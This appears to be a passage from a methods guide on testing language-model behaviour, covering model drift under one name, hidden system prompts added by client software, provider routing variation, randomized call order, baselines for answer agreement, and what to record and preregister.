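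Other tests have also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Huang's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, in which the order effect roughly halved, also found that the low reasoning setting produced reasoning in 59 percent of runs in June but in none in August. By August the model had also begun to refuse two dilemmas. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

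The software between the tester and the model can matter too. Huang intercepted the text that command-line coding programs send along with a question. By default, the Claude program added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools. Even its smallest setting added about 500 characters. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the share of readable answers differed by 41 percentage points between replies collected through such programs and replies to direct calls to the model. For Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only 0.1 points. The two sets of replies came from different dates, so the software may not explain the whole gap for Haiku.

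Several companies may serve the same open model under one name. In Alonso's experiment, OpenRouter spread the calls to Llama 3.3 70B over 13 providers, and the rate of choosing the first option varied by up to 8 points between providers of a single model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16 percent of requests to a hosted service. Choosing one provider in advance avoids the variation between providers but not such routing errors.

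Sending the calls in random order is the most important precaution. A tester who finishes all the "support" prompts before starting the "oppose" prompts could mistake the effect of a model update for an effect of the verb. With a random order, an update affects all the formats about equally, and comparing early and late calls may reveal it.

That comparison needs a baseline, because a model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan recommends comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference beyond chance. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6 percent. An agreement rate of 86 percent would therefore be normal for GPT-5.6 Luna but a warning sign for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

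A cheaper check is possible if the provider returns token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that requests with one token of input and one of output can reveal a change to the model as small as a single step of further training. However, only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned these probabilities, and a detectable change may not affect the answers being studied.

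### What to record and report

The tester should save every raw reply in order to fix parsing mistakes later without querying the model again. In Huang's study, one strict parser read only 12 percent of Claude Haiku's replies when the labels were plus and minus signs, because the model put a backslash before the sign. A corrected parser read 97.5 percent.

| Record | Details to report |
|---|---|
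| Prompt | Full text of every version, including scores, definitions and line breaks |
| Model | Exact name and version, provider, and the date and time of each call |
| Reasoning | Requested setting and the number of reasoning tokens in each reply |
| Added text | System prompt, client software and any tools |
| Sampling | Temperature, length limit and number of runs |
| Readout | Parsing rule, judge model if any, and agreement with hand labels |
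| Missing answers | Refusals, unclear or unreadable replies, and failed calls, for each prompt |
| Results | Shares and intervals for each wording and format, as well as averages |
| Plan | Hypotheses, main comparisons and exclusions, fixed before the test |

Turning reasoning on or off can change the conclusion of a test. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as that share rose.

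Fixing the hypotheses in advance matters because a test with many formats offers many chances to find a striking difference by luck. A useful hypothesis specifies the comparison and the size of effect that would count, such as "a one-point penalty for skipping lowers the skip share by at least 10 percentage points". Moon wrote down the hypotheses and computed a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document. A hash alone can't prove when the plan was written, so an outside service should also date it.

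The plan should also state what would count as no effect, because an interval that includes zero may also include a large effect. For the prompts that named "I abstain" as a reply, Moon decided in advance to treat raising the threshold as having no practical effect if the upper bound on the increase in skipping was below 3 points. The upper bound was −0.4 points, which met that standard.
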